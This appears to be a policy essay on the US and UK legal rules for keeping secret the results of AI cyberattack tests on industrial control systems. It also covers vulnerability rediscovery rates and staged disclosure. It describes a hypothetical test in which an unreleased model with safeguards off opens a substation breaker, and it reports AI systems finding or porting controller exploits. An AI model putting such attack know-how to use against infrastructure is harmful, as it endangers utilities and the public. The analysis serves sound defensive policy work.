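The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), better known as Executive Order 13526, sets the conditions for classifying information. The government must own, produce or control the information, and it must concern one of eight subjects, which include intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of infrastructure relating to national security. An authorised official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could do. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post by the head of ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system. The order does not normally cover a firm that tests AI in its own laboratory for its own purposes, as Booz Allen did.

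Engineers at national laboratories usually can't classify a result on their own authority. They apply earlier decisions, which agencies collect in classification guides. If a guide classified successful attacks on substations that supply military bases, engineers would have to mark any report of one as classified. If they think a result is sensitive but have no authority to classify it, they have to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

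An official who classifies a test result must also set a date or event for its release. If the official can't settle on an earlier date, the default is ten years, which is far longer than most capability findings stay useful. The event could be the model's public release, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone uses such an event for AI tests. Historically valuable records normally become public after 25 years, but an agency can keep them secret for longer if they reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure. This exemption might matter for a controller that stays in service for 40 years.

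Leaked information stays classified. If a newspaper printed the NSA's score for a model, a cleared engineer still couldn't confirm it to the utility he was advising. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record if the record's existence is classified.

Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake, to spare a person, organisation or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they must leave it unclassified. The second rule gives nobody a right to go to court, which makes it weaker than it sounds.

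### Protection for infrastructure information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 established Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). A company submits information to CISA's PCII programme with a statement that it expects protection, and CISA's staff check that the information qualifies. The submission must be voluntary, so information that an agency used its legal powers to obtain doesn't qualify. The U.S. Code's definition of critical infrastructure information includes past security tests, risk audits and operational problems. Agencies can't release PCII under FOIA. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent.

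The protection covers only the submission, not the underlying facts. A waterworks that sends CISA a list of its unpatched controllers can still publish that list. A regulator with its own power to inspect the controllers can still inspect them and use what it finds.

CEII works differently because the government applies the label. The Energy Department or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can designate information that an agency generated or a company supplied. The designation can therefore cover a laboratory's own findings, including those from an AI model. The information has to be specific enough to help someone plan an attack, so a power line's location alone doesn't qualify. Researchers and others with a good reason can ask for access if they sign a nondisclosure agreement.

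CEII is an energy rule. It could cover much of a Stormbreaker test on a simulated substation if the simulation copied an important part of the real grid, but it would not cover a test on Pacific Northwest's model water plant. For tests on water systems, the government would have to rely on PCII, classification, or whatever the other rules allow.

### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lawyers often call "CISA 2015", encourages companies to share information about threats with the government and each other. Its name is unrelated to that of the agency CISA. The information it protects includes "cyber threat indicators", a term that covers security flaws as well as traces of an intruder. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies must remove personal information before sharing.

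Once a company has shared an indicator with the federal government under the Act, the U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold it from the public "without discretion", so officials can't choose to release it in response to a request. Governments also can't use it to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities, although they can use it to write new cybersecurity regulations. The Act also protects companies from some lawsuits, and exempts them from antitrust law when they help each other against attacks.

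Congress made the Act temporary. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), it lapsed on 30 September 2025, was restored after about six weeks, and was then kept in force by short extensions, the latest of which was due to end on 30 September 2026. The president signed another stopgap on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moves the expiry to 11 December 2026.

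The Act therefore remained in force in early December but was due to expire within days. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the bill. Roll Call reported in October that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

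Information shared while the Act is in force keeps its protection under the U.S. Code even if the Act later lapses. A flaw that a utility reported on 10 December would stay exempt from FOIA, but one reported on 12 December might not be, unless Congress had acted or the utility had used PCII instead.

### What FOIA adds

FOIA requires agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, including PCII, CEII and information covered by the 2015 Act. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

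Exemption 4 can cover information that a laboratory obtains from a developer, such as an explanation of how its model works. But when the laboratory runs the model against a pump controller and counts the successes, it produces the information itself, so the developer would have trouble arguing that Exemption 4 alone covers the score. The CRADA statute partly fills this gap by letting a laboratory treat some results as if the developer had supplied them.

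Agencies used to withhold many sensitive but unclassified records, such as security plans, under a broad reading of the Freedom of Information Act's Exemption 2, which concerns internal personnel rules. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected that reading and suggested that the government could classify such material or ask Congress for a new exemption. An agency with an embarrassing or alarming test result now has more reason to classify it or to find a statute that allows the agency to withhold it.

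A 1959 law specific to the NSA lets the agency withhold information about its activities, even if that information is unclassified. If the White House declassified all the scores on the NSA's benchmark, the agency could probably still refuse a request for them.

If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate out. Executive Order 13526 makes this easier by requiring officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum. A laboratory that plans to publish can put its score on the first page and its attack logs in the addendum, since the score is much harder to extract when the two are mixed in every paragraph.

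Most of the exemptions permit secrecy without requiring it, and FOIA doesn't oblige an agency to publish test results that nobody has requested.

### Why the UK's two testers have different obligations

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to government departments but not to GCHQ, which includes NCSC. The public therefore can't use the Act to make NCSC release anything, but the department that AISI belongs to has to answer requests.

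Two exemptions could still protect AISI's results. Section 23 covers information that came from or relates to GCHQ or another listed security body, even if an ordinary department holds it. The exemption is absolute, so the department doesn't have to consider whether the public would benefit from release. Section 24 covers other information that has to stay secret to safeguard national security. The department must release this information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release. A minister can sign a certificate that serves as conclusive evidence that either exemption applies, but the certificate can be appealed to a tribunal.

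Suppose someone asks the department where the seven failed attempts on Cooling Tower stopped. If AISI worked this out from its own records, section 23 probably doesn't apply. To withhold the answer, the department would have to argue under section 24 that releasing one sentence about a fictional plant would endanger national security, which would be difficult. A request for NCSC's comments on the design of Zero Energy would almost certainly fail under section 23, however harmless the comments were.

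Working closely with NCSC makes AISI's tests more realistic but brings more of AISI's records under the absolute exemption. This does not stop AISI from publishing results voluntarily, as it did with the Zero Energy scores.

Neither exemption has a fixed end date, though section 23 stops being absolute for old records in the National Archives. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an official who makes a damaging disclosure about security or intelligence can go to prison for up to two years, and for GCHQ staff the prosecution doesn't have to prove damage. The UK's FOI law has no close equivalent of PCII, so a developer or a utility would rely on the exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests. The commercial interests exemption requires a public interest test, so a company that lends AISI a model has somewhat less certainty than one that submits a flaw to the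 US government.

### An invented substation test

In a hypothetical case, a US national laboratory builds a replica of a transmission substation owned by a utility called Eastmere Power. Eastmere has submitted its network diagram through the PCII programme, and CISA has shared it with the laboratory. A developer has supplied an unreleased model under a CRADA, with its safeguards turned off.

The testers give the model 20 attempts to open a circuit breaker, and it succeeds in six. In four of those, it exploits a previously unreported flaw in a protective relay. In the other two, it logs in with the manufacturer's default password. For ten of the 20 attempts, the testers give the model a description, taken from classified reports, of a foreign intelligence service's methods.

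| Part of the laboratory's report | What may block it | What the laboratory could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | The CRADA, if it makes results confidential | Six successes in 20 attempts, safeguards off |
| Name of the model | The CRADA, probably until release | "An unreleased model", with the name to follow |
| Network diagram | PCII, and perhaps CEII | General features, such as a firewall and no monitoring |
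| Relay flaw | CEII | An advisory once the manufacturer has a fix |
| Logs of the attacks | CEII; classification where they reveal the foreign methods | The number of steps and where failed attempts stopped |
| Foreign service's methods | Classification | Nothing |

The score is the easiest part of a test result to release. None of the infrastructure rules seems to cover a bare success rate on an unnamed substation, and an official who wanted to classify it would have to identify damage that its release would cause. The laboratory should also publish the number of attempts, since six successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 54%.

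Publishing a breakdown of the score is riskier than publishing the total. If five of the six successes came from the ten attempts that used the foreign service's methods, the breakdown would reveal that those methods work well and that the US knows about them. The laboratory could publish the total and classify the breakdown.

The network diagram is harder to publish because Eastmere's protection still applies to it in the report. Without Eastmere's written consent, the laboratory would have to describe the network in terms general enough to fit many substations. The 2002 Act lets the government issue public warnings based on protected submissions, as long as it hides the source and any sensitive business details.

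If Eastmere had emailed the diagram to the laboratory instead of submitting it through the PCII programme, the diagram wouldn't have been PCII. The Energy Department could still have designated it as CEII, and a contract could still have barred the laboratory from disclosing it.

A public version might therefore read: "An unreleased AI model, with its safeguards off, opened a circuit breaker on a replica substation in six of 20 attempts. Two of the successes used a factory password. The network had a firewall but no monitoring." Other utilities could respond by changing their passwords and installing monitoring, without learning whose substation it was. They would still want to know about the relay, and the manufacturer could tell its customers privately before anything was published.

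### How harmless facts become secret together

Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that no single fact reveals and that meets the usual standard for classification. DoD's training material *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* also warns staff that combining unclassified information can make it classified.

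In the Eastmere case, the laboratory might want to publish the score and the make of the relay. The manufacturer's website lists Eastmere as a customer. A public planning document shows that one Eastmere substation supplies an air force base. The developer has since put the model on sale. Each fact is harmless or already public, but a reader who combines them can work out which model to buy, which device to attack and which base might lose power.

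This is a reasonable ground for secrecy, but an agency can abuse it. Almost any fact about a power grid might be dangerous when combined with some other fact, and the agency can't easily explain the combination to a critic without revealing it. The order limits the rule by requiring that the new connection itself be capable of damaging national security. In this example, the laboratory could remove the danger by leaving out the make of the relay. Classifying the score as well would add little protection, because the score isn't what links the model to the base.

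The rule also protects less when most of the pieces are public. An intelligence service with a good AI model can find them in planning documents and customer lists, so the government gains most by withholding the piece that only it has.

### How Gold Eagle brings findings under protection

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, also comes from Trump's June order, which gave agencies 30 days to set it up. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse was already taking in flaws and ranking them by urgency. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA.

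*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how Gold Eagle handles flaws found by AI. When a participant reports a flaw, Gold Eagle checks that it is real and that nobody has already reported it. It then uses VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA was already using, to pass the report to the software's maker and others who need it. Companies should continue to use VINCE directly for flaws found without AI.

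If Eastmere learned of the relay flaw and reported it to Gold Eagle, the report would probably count as a cyber threat indicator under the 2015 Act. The government would then have to keep Eastmere's report from the public indefinitely, even though the flaw itself might appear in an advisory a few months later. If a government employee found the flaw and entered it, it would be less clear whether the Act applied, because the Act protects what outsiders share with the government. The Energy Department might need to designate the flaw as CEII instead.

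The model's score doesn't fit the Act's definition of an indicator as well. An indicator must be information necessary to describe or identify a threat, and people can understand what is wrong with the relay without knowing that the model succeeded in six of 20 attempts. But if Eastmere submitted the laboratory's whole report, a cautious official might withhold all of it. The laboratory's own copy would not become secret just because Eastmere had sent one to Gold Eagle.

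Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether their participation qualifies for the Act's protection, and suggests that contracts could fill any gaps. Outsiders can't check those contracts. In its motion for the release of records, Protect Democracy argues that the government has not disclosed who participates, on what terms or under what legal authority. It also quotes a senior official's warning, first reported by The Record, that without the 2015 Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged". As a party to the case, Protect Democracy has an interest in stressing the secrecy, but the official's remark suggests that the government doesn't think contracts would be an adequate substitute for the Act.

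### Whether the rules mainly spare companies embarrassment

Critics fairly object that companies can use these rules to hide their own failures. A utility that ignored warnings about its controllers can submit the evidence as PCII, and a manufacturer can report a flaw caused by its own carelessness to Gold Eagle. In both cases the company chooses what to submit, and the government then has to keep the submission from the public. Executive Order 13526 bans the use of classification to prevent embarrassment, but PCII and the 2015 Act have no equivalent ban. They protect a submission whatever the company's motive, even if secrecy spares the company ridicule rather than protecting something like a town's water supply.

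The usual reply is that companies would otherwise keep quiet, and the government and other utilities would learn nothing. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the legal protections. These groups benefit from the protections, so their warning isn't neutral evidence, but they know better than most what their members' lawyers will allow. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* likewise describes the clearinghouse as dependent on industry trusting it enough to share.

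Outsiders could use the lapse in autumn 2025 to test this if agencies published the number of reports they received from companies each month. The counts would show whether sharing fell when the protections disappeared and recovered when they returned. A large drop would be good evidence for the industry's position, but a small one would be inconclusive because the lapse lasted only six weeks and many companies may have expected Congress to restore the Act.

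Even without those figures, the reply is convincing for flaws and network diagrams. The government can often get them only from the company, and Eastmere would be foolish to hand over a map of its defences if any stranger could request a copy. Regulators also keep some power, because sharing facts about an incident under the 2015 Act neither removes a company's legal duty to report it nor stops a federal investigation.

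The reply is much weaker for test scores. The laboratory produces the score, so the company has nothing to withhold except the model. Developers could refuse to lend their models to a tester that publishes bad results. Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from AISI in September, which makes that risk worth taking seriously, although the company's motive isn't known. But OpenAI let AISI test both Astra models after AISI had published figures for GPT-5.5, which suggests that at least one large developer will accept published scores.

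## Whether equipment that cannot be patched justifies keeping findings secret

A laboratory that can legally withhold a finding still has to decide whether it should. For industrial equipment, the usual reason to withhold is that owners can't patch it quickly, so attackers could use a published flaw for years. This justifies keeping many flaws secret for a while. It is a much weaker reason for keeping them secret as long as the equipment lasts, and it barely applies to scores that measure what an AI model can do.

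### Why publication could help attackers for years

The argument has four steps:

1. Industrial devices stay in service for decades.
2. Operators have to stop the process to install a patch, and many old devices have no patch.
3. Many industrial protocols, the shared languages in which devices exchange commands, don't check who sent a command. Patching one device does not change that.
4. Attackers can therefore go on using a published flaw for years.

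EPICS, software that runs particle accelerators and fusion experiments, is a good example of a system that is hard to patch. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says facilities freeze their installations for years at a time because rebuilding a control system means stopping the experiments. The EPICS protocol grants permissions based on the names of the user and the computer, without cryptographic proof of either. According to *Long-Hidden Flaws Patched in EPICS Research Facility Control Software* (Kovacs, 2026), CISA disclosed four flaws in the software in October, one of which could let an attacker run their own code. Patches exist, but a laboratory in the middle of a freeze may not install them until its next rebuild.

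Even ordinary servers can take a long time to patch. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that a patch for EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware, could take months to reach the machines that need it.

Attackers can exploit a flaw before many plants have a chance to patch it. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026. If every plant shut down once a year to install all available patches, on dates spread evenly over the calendar, only 22% of plants (80 ÷ 365) would have shut down within 80 days of a flaw's disclosure. The other 78% would still be vulnerable, even if the manufacturer had released a patch on the first day.

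The third step is true, but it supports secrecy less than it seems to. If a protocol accepts commands from anyone, its public specification usually makes that clear, so an agency can't keep the weakness secret. The malware that cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016 did so mainly by sending valid commands to the grid's equipment.

Secrecy also doesn't make anyone replace a weak protocol. American freight trains use a radio link between the locomotive and a device on the last car that can apply the brakes, and the link does not authenticate its commands. The researcher Neil Smith reported this to the US government in 2012. When CISA published an advisory in July 2025, after 13 years of discretion, the link had still not been replaced. Security Boulevard wrote that the railways had ignored the problem for 20 years.

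### The odds that a flaw stays secret

Keeping a flaw secret protects plants only until someone else finds it, which researchers call rediscovery. If rediscovery has the same probability p each year, a flaw stays secret for T years with probability (1 − p)^T.

The best-known estimates of p date from 2017, before AI was finding many flaws. Ablon's RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, covers 207 flaws and their exploits, which a private research group collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. At that rate, a flaw has a 31% chance of staying secret for 20 years (0.943²⁰ ≈ 0.31).

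But the same data support a much higher rate. RAND put the average life of a secret flaw at 6.9 years and found that only a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. At 5.7% a year, 57% would have lasted that long. A constant rate of about 13.5% would fit the average life. The gap may be partly because 5.7% is a median, which a few years with high rates hardly affect. Some flaws also disappeared for other reasons, such as a developer rewriting the code, which would not help a plant that never installed the new version.

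*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among 2,679 serious flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two finders had independently reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version had put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%, according to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. Herr, Schneier and Morris lowered their estimates after finding that some duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice.

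| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Where the figure comes from | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 20 years | Average time someone else knows, out of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Invented, for comparison | 95% | 82% | 2 years |
| 5.7% | RAND's median | 75% | 31% | 8 years |
| 13.5% | RAND's average life | 48% | 6% | 13 years |
| 20% | Close to Android's share | 33% | 1% | 16 years |

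These studies probably undercount rediscovery. Herr and his co-authors could detect duplicate reports only between the first report of a flaw and its public disclosure, after which people have little reason to report it again. RAND could count only discoveries that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy have a slightly different worry, that an adversary will find the same flaw and also keep it secret.

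The formula has the opposite fault, because it treats all flaws as equally hard to find. Suppose half of them have a 20% chance of rediscovery each year and the other half 1%. The average is 10.5%, and at that rate the formula predicts that 11% will still be secret after 20 years. The true figure would be 41%, and nearly all of those would be flaws that are hard to find. Herr and his co-authors found signs of such a mixture. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An agency that has kept a flaw for a year without hearing of it elsewhere can therefore be somewhat more confident that it is hard to find.

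Neither study was about industrial controllers, and far fewer people look for flaws in those than in phones. As far as anyone knows, the four EPICS flaws went unnoticed for 14.5 to 31.5 years. Before AI, the yearly rate for this kind of software may well have been below 5.7%.

### What AI has done to those odds

Cipher, an autonomous system from Causal Security, found all four EPICS flaws in three hours and 49 minutes, according to Krell. A hostile intelligence service with a similar system could presumably have done the same, so the decades of obscurity before 2026 are a poor guide to how long such flaws will stay hidden now.

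Developers of other open-source software are already seeing more cases of different people independently finding the same bug. Perhaps a third of valid security bugs in Samba, which lets different kinds of computers share files, are now reported more than once, according to Samba developer Douglas Bagnall (2026) in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. In the same discussion, Greg KH (2026), a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within days of each other. The kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public, in an exchange quoted by Tarreau (2026) in *Documentation*. Under the kernel's new guidelines, people should usually discuss such bugs openly but keep exploit code private, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug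 Guidelines*.

These reports don't give a yearly rate for controllers. They cover flaws that AI has already found at least once in code that anyone can download, and these are likely to be the easier ones to find. The firmware in a controller is often proprietary, so an attacker may have to buy the device and extract the code before a model can search it. A state could easily afford to do this, but it would be harder for a casual criminal.

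A flaw that has stayed secret for years can quickly become likely to be exposed if the rate of rediscovery rises. If the chance of rediscovery was 2% a year from 2016 to 2026, a flaw that an agency found in 2016 had an 82% chance of still being secret in 2026. If the rate then jumped to 30% a year, that chance would fall to 28% by 2029. An agency that decided in 2016 to keep the flaw secret for the life of the controller would need to reconsider.

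VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, identified 1,061 flaws in the first half of 2026 as found with AI's help. Attackers exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general, CyberScoop reports. So AI had not made the average published flaw more dangerous. But the count can't include flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves, and attacks on industrial equipment are probably easier to miss than attacks on websites.

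AI also strengthens one argument for secrecy. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into a working exploit. A company whose computers update overnight can tolerate this, but a waterworks that will not install the patch for a year is worse off. The participants in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* were mostly thinking about software that is updated quickly, so "treat it as public" is better advice for the Linux kernel than for a pump controller.

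### Whether operators can act on a warning

The case for long secrecy depends heavily on what operators could do, besides patching, if they knew about the flaw. CISA's *Schneider Electric ConneXium Network Manager*, an advisory about a network management tool, recommends minimising the network exposure of control devices, which would also help against many flaws in other products. For example, a utility can put a firewall in front of an old controller without changing the controller or stopping the pump it controls.

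Suppose an agency finds a flaw in a controller with 20 years of service left. If the agency published the flaw, operators would shield their controllers within two years, but attackers would know about it until then. If the agency told nobody and rediscovery ran at 5.7% a year, someone else would know about the flaw for about eight of the 20 years on average, while operators remained unaware. By this rough measure, secrecy would match publication's two years of exposure only if the rediscovery rate were about 1% a year.

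The comparison slightly understates the case for secrecy. Publication informs every attacker at once, while rediscovery may inform only one person, who might report the flaw instead of using it. Some operators would also never install a firewall. If no operator could shield the device, the agency should probably keep the flaw secret, because the equipment's long life means publication would leave every plant exposed for 20 years. But if operators can act, that long life is a reason to tell them, because they would otherwise spend more years depending on a secret that gets less reliable.

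RAND's study suggests another possible defence of secrecy. If a product has many flaws, publishing one leaves attackers with plenty of others, so the owners gain little. Roland Lindsey of the security firm Finite State told The IT Nerd that the vast majority of firmware and software contains serious undetected flaws and that finding them is "now trivial". His company sells security for such products, so he may be overstating the problem. But if he is right, hiding one flaw also does little to protect the owners. They would do better to shield the whole controller, and to do that they need to know that it is weak but not exactly where the flaws are.

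### Publishing to force manufacturers to act

Some researchers have published flaws in controllers mainly to embarrass manufacturers into fixing them. In January 2012, the consulting firm Digital Bond presented Project Basecamp at a security conference in Miami. The project's volunteers had examined controllers from General Electric, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and other manufacturers, and found weaknesses in nearly all of them. They published the flaws without warning the manufacturers first, and released modules for Metasploit, a free attack tool, that let anyone demonstrate the flaws to a sceptical plant manager or use them to attack a plant.

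Dale Peterson, who ran Digital Bond, argued that the industry had known about these weaknesses for a decade and done nothing. Government alerts followed, and manufacturers fixed some individual bugs. Progress was much slower on the underlying problem, which was that many controllers would accept commands from anyone who could connect to them.

Ten years later, the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a set of 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers. Most were design weaknesses, such as missing authentication or passwords that an intruder could easily recover. About three-quarters of the affected product families had a security certification.

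Forescout was more careful than Digital Bond. It worked with CISA and the manufacturers, and CISA issued advisories on the affected products. Forescout did not disclose two flaws in Schneider Electric's Modicon controllers until early 2023, at the company's request. Some manufacturers released fixes, while others could only advise customers to isolate the equipment or buy a newer model.

Basecamp is therefore fairly good evidence that publication alone doesn't make manufacturers redesign their products, at least not within ten years. But it gives little reason to think secrecy would have worked better, because manufacturers could have fixed the weaknesses quietly before 2012 and mostly hadn't. Both projects did help buyers, since a utility choosing a new controller could ask whether it authenticated commands.

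Releasing working exploits is harder to defend now than it was in 2012, because an exploit published for one product may endanger owners of similar products whose manufacturers have had no warning. Forescout's researchers recently used Claude to adapt an exploit for one WAGO controller to another model. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the job took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and ended with the device permanently disabled. That would be a failure for a criminal who wanted to control a pump quietly, but it might not matter to one who wanted to stop it.

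### Releasing a flaw in stages

Agencies have several options between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and they can combine them.

| Approach | Who learns what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operators first | Owners get the product's name and protective steps | The warning may leak |
| Protective steps only | Everyone learns how to shield the product, but few learn the flaw | Attackers learn which product to examine |
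| Delayed release | Everyone gets the details after a set date | Some plants will still be exposed |
| Flaw without exploit | Everyone gets a description but no attack code | AI may help attackers write the code |

A private warning works best when few people need it. If an agency warns 20 power companies and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the warning has a 98% chance of staying private. With 1,000 small water utilities, that chance falls to 37%, and the utilities that would benefit most may have nobody on staff who reads such warnings. For widely used equipment, the agency should expect a warning to stay private for weeks or months, and should have a public version ready.

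On one day in August 2025, CISA (2025) released seven advisories on industrial and medical products, including an update on the train radio link. Because CISA published a flaw in train brakes while the old equipment was still in use, it will struggle to argue that long service life always requires secrecy.

The length of a delay matters more than it used to. Researchers usually give manufacturers about 90 days before publishing, and CyberScoop noted that RAND found only 0.87% of flaws were rediscovered over such a period. At that rate, waiting would add almost no risk for a plant. But Bagnall estimates that a third of Samba flaws now have a second finder before release, and if that is true of flaws in general, 90 days of silence is risky. A sensible compromise would be to publish the protective steps early, withhold the technical details until most plants have had a scheduled shutdown, and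 release everything sooner if someone else reports the flaw or attacks begin.

For the relay flaw at the fictional Eastmere Power, the laboratory might tell the manufacturer on the first day and the relay's known owners within two weeks. After 60 days it could publish advice to isolate that type of relay, and after a year it could publish the details of the flaw. It would never need to publish the exploit, because operators can check whether they own the relay without attacking it. Patching delays don't justify an agency keeping the flaw secret for its own intelligence work.

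### Scores for AI models

The long life of equipment hardly justifies keeping a finding about a model's capability secret, because the model's score goes out of date long before the equipment is replaced. Secrecy also does little to protect the score, since anyone with the model and a suitable testbed can produce a similar one. Booz Allen has already published results from its own laboratory, as Townsend reported.

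The best reply is that attackers can use a published success rate to choose their tools. For example, Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. A criminal who had been failing with a weaker model might read that and switch. Ruling out bad models himself would take time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, ten runs with each of five models would cost $8,400, and he would still need realistic equipment to attack.

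Publishing findings about equipment that cannot be patched carries a real risk, but probably a small one for well-known models. Attackers have already found AI useful against controllers. In August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write exploitation scripts for exposed Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). Criminals can also read general rankings of AI models, and the model that is best at attacking office networks is a reasonable first guess for attacking a plant.

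The reply is stronger when the result would surprise people. Suppose a little-known open-weight model fails at most hacking tasks but, with one special tool, takes over controllers in 15 of 20 attempts. Naming the model and the tool would save an attacker a lot of searching, and the developer could not withdraw the model afterwards. An agency could publish the success rate, withhold both names for a few months, and privately inform the operators of similar equipment.

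Operators who can't patch their equipment also need the scores more than others do. A company that can patch within a day may not care much whether AI attacks succeed 10% or 60% of the time, since it will install the patch either way. A waterworks with a 25-year-old controller has to accept the risk, pay for monitoring or replace the controller early, and the right choice depends a good deal on that percentage.

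## Earlier tests on Siemens controllers and the Aurora generator

Idaho National Laboratory was testing industrial control systems for security flaws by 2003. Manufacturers lent it their equipment, and it kept most of the findings private. The tests were meant to improve defenses, but attackers could also use the findings. In 2011 the New York Times suggested that the laboratory's work might have helped the makers of the Stuxnet cyberweapon.

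### The National SCADA Test Bed

The Energy Department paid for many of these tests through its National SCADA Test Bed programme. Idaho National Laboratory's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008) covers 16 assessments from 2003 to 2007. Each manufacturer signed a cooperative research and development agreement or a nondisclosure agreement and supplied hardware, software and technical support. The laboratory planned and ran the test, then reported the results to the manufacturer. The agreements protected the manufacturer from public disclosure of the findings.

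The manufacturer explained to the testers how its system worked, and they often started on the control network, assuming that an attacker had already got through the outer defences. AISI assumes something similar when it gives a model initial access. A laboratory assessment took two or three months and up to 900 hours of researchers' time. Testers also spent two or three weeks at a time with utilities, where they attacked a backup or test copy instead of the running system. Even 900 hours wasn't enough to examine everything, so Idaho warned that a system could have flaws that its report didn't list.

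Idaho National Laboratory pooled the results and published the common weaknesses without naming products, so that other companies could get some of this information. Its *NSTB Assessments Summary Report* (2010) extends the pool to 24 assessments. The programme released nothing attributable to a manufacturer without that manufacturer's written agreement. A utility could therefore learn that many control systems accepted forged commands, but not whether its own did. It could ask its supplier, but while some manufacturers shared their results with customers, others thought any disclosure would expose those customers to attack.

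The Federation of American Scientists found the weaknesses in the 2010 report unsurprising but thought describing them in detail would help public discussion. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published similar summaries of its own assessments. Findings From the Field's *ICS Security Progress Masked by Vulnerability Reports* (2010) objected that a casual reader of the two agencies' reports would think nothing had improved, when much had. Pooling several years of results can easily give that impression, because a flaw testers found in 2003 still counts in the 2010 total even if the manufacturer fixed it in 2005.

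The programme also gives some evidence of what private disclosure achieves, since Idaho told only the responsible manufacturer about each flaw. By 2008 most of the systems had changed in some way to improve security. But in 2010 Idaho wrote that it had seen little progress since 2003 in fixing flaws or developing new products securely, although operating system and network security had improved a lot. Many companies had decided that the work would take too long, cost too much or make their products incompatible with older equipment. Project Basecamp's public disclosures in 2012 didn't get controllers redesigned quickly either, so the cost of redesign was probably the main obstacle with either kind of disclosure.

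### What Idaho and Siemens tested in 2008

The tests that later drew suspicion had a different sponsor, the Department of Homeland Security's Control Systems Security Program, which shared Idaho's test centre with the Energy Department. Siemens, the German manufacturer, also invested in them. Marty Edwards of Idaho National Laboratory and Todd Stauffer of Siemens described the plans in *Control System Security Assessments* (2008), a slide presentation at a Siemens users' conference.

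The product was PCS 7, a system for running plants such as chemical works. Siemens wanted to check and improve its security, learn how attackers work and help customers comply with new regulations. It also wanted to draw on the programme's unusual skills, citing the example of Aurora, the 2007 experiment in which Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator.

The testers had seven targets, in order of priority. The second was to log in to the engineering station, the computer that engineers use to develop and maintain the plant's control programs and its safety system. The sixth was to change the plant's configuration from that station without anyone noticing. One lesson in the slides is that the engineering system "has the keys to the kingdom". The slides don't describe any specific flaw in PCS 7.

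Defensive research can come close to planning an attack. Another part of the Homeland Security programme developed scenarios that combined flaws with particular tactics "to achieve maximum consequence".

### Whether the tests helped the makers of Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In January 2011 the New York Times reported that American and Israeli intelligence services had developed it together. *Israel tested Stuxnet on Iran, with US help* (2011), a summary of the Times report, says the worm apparently shut down a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

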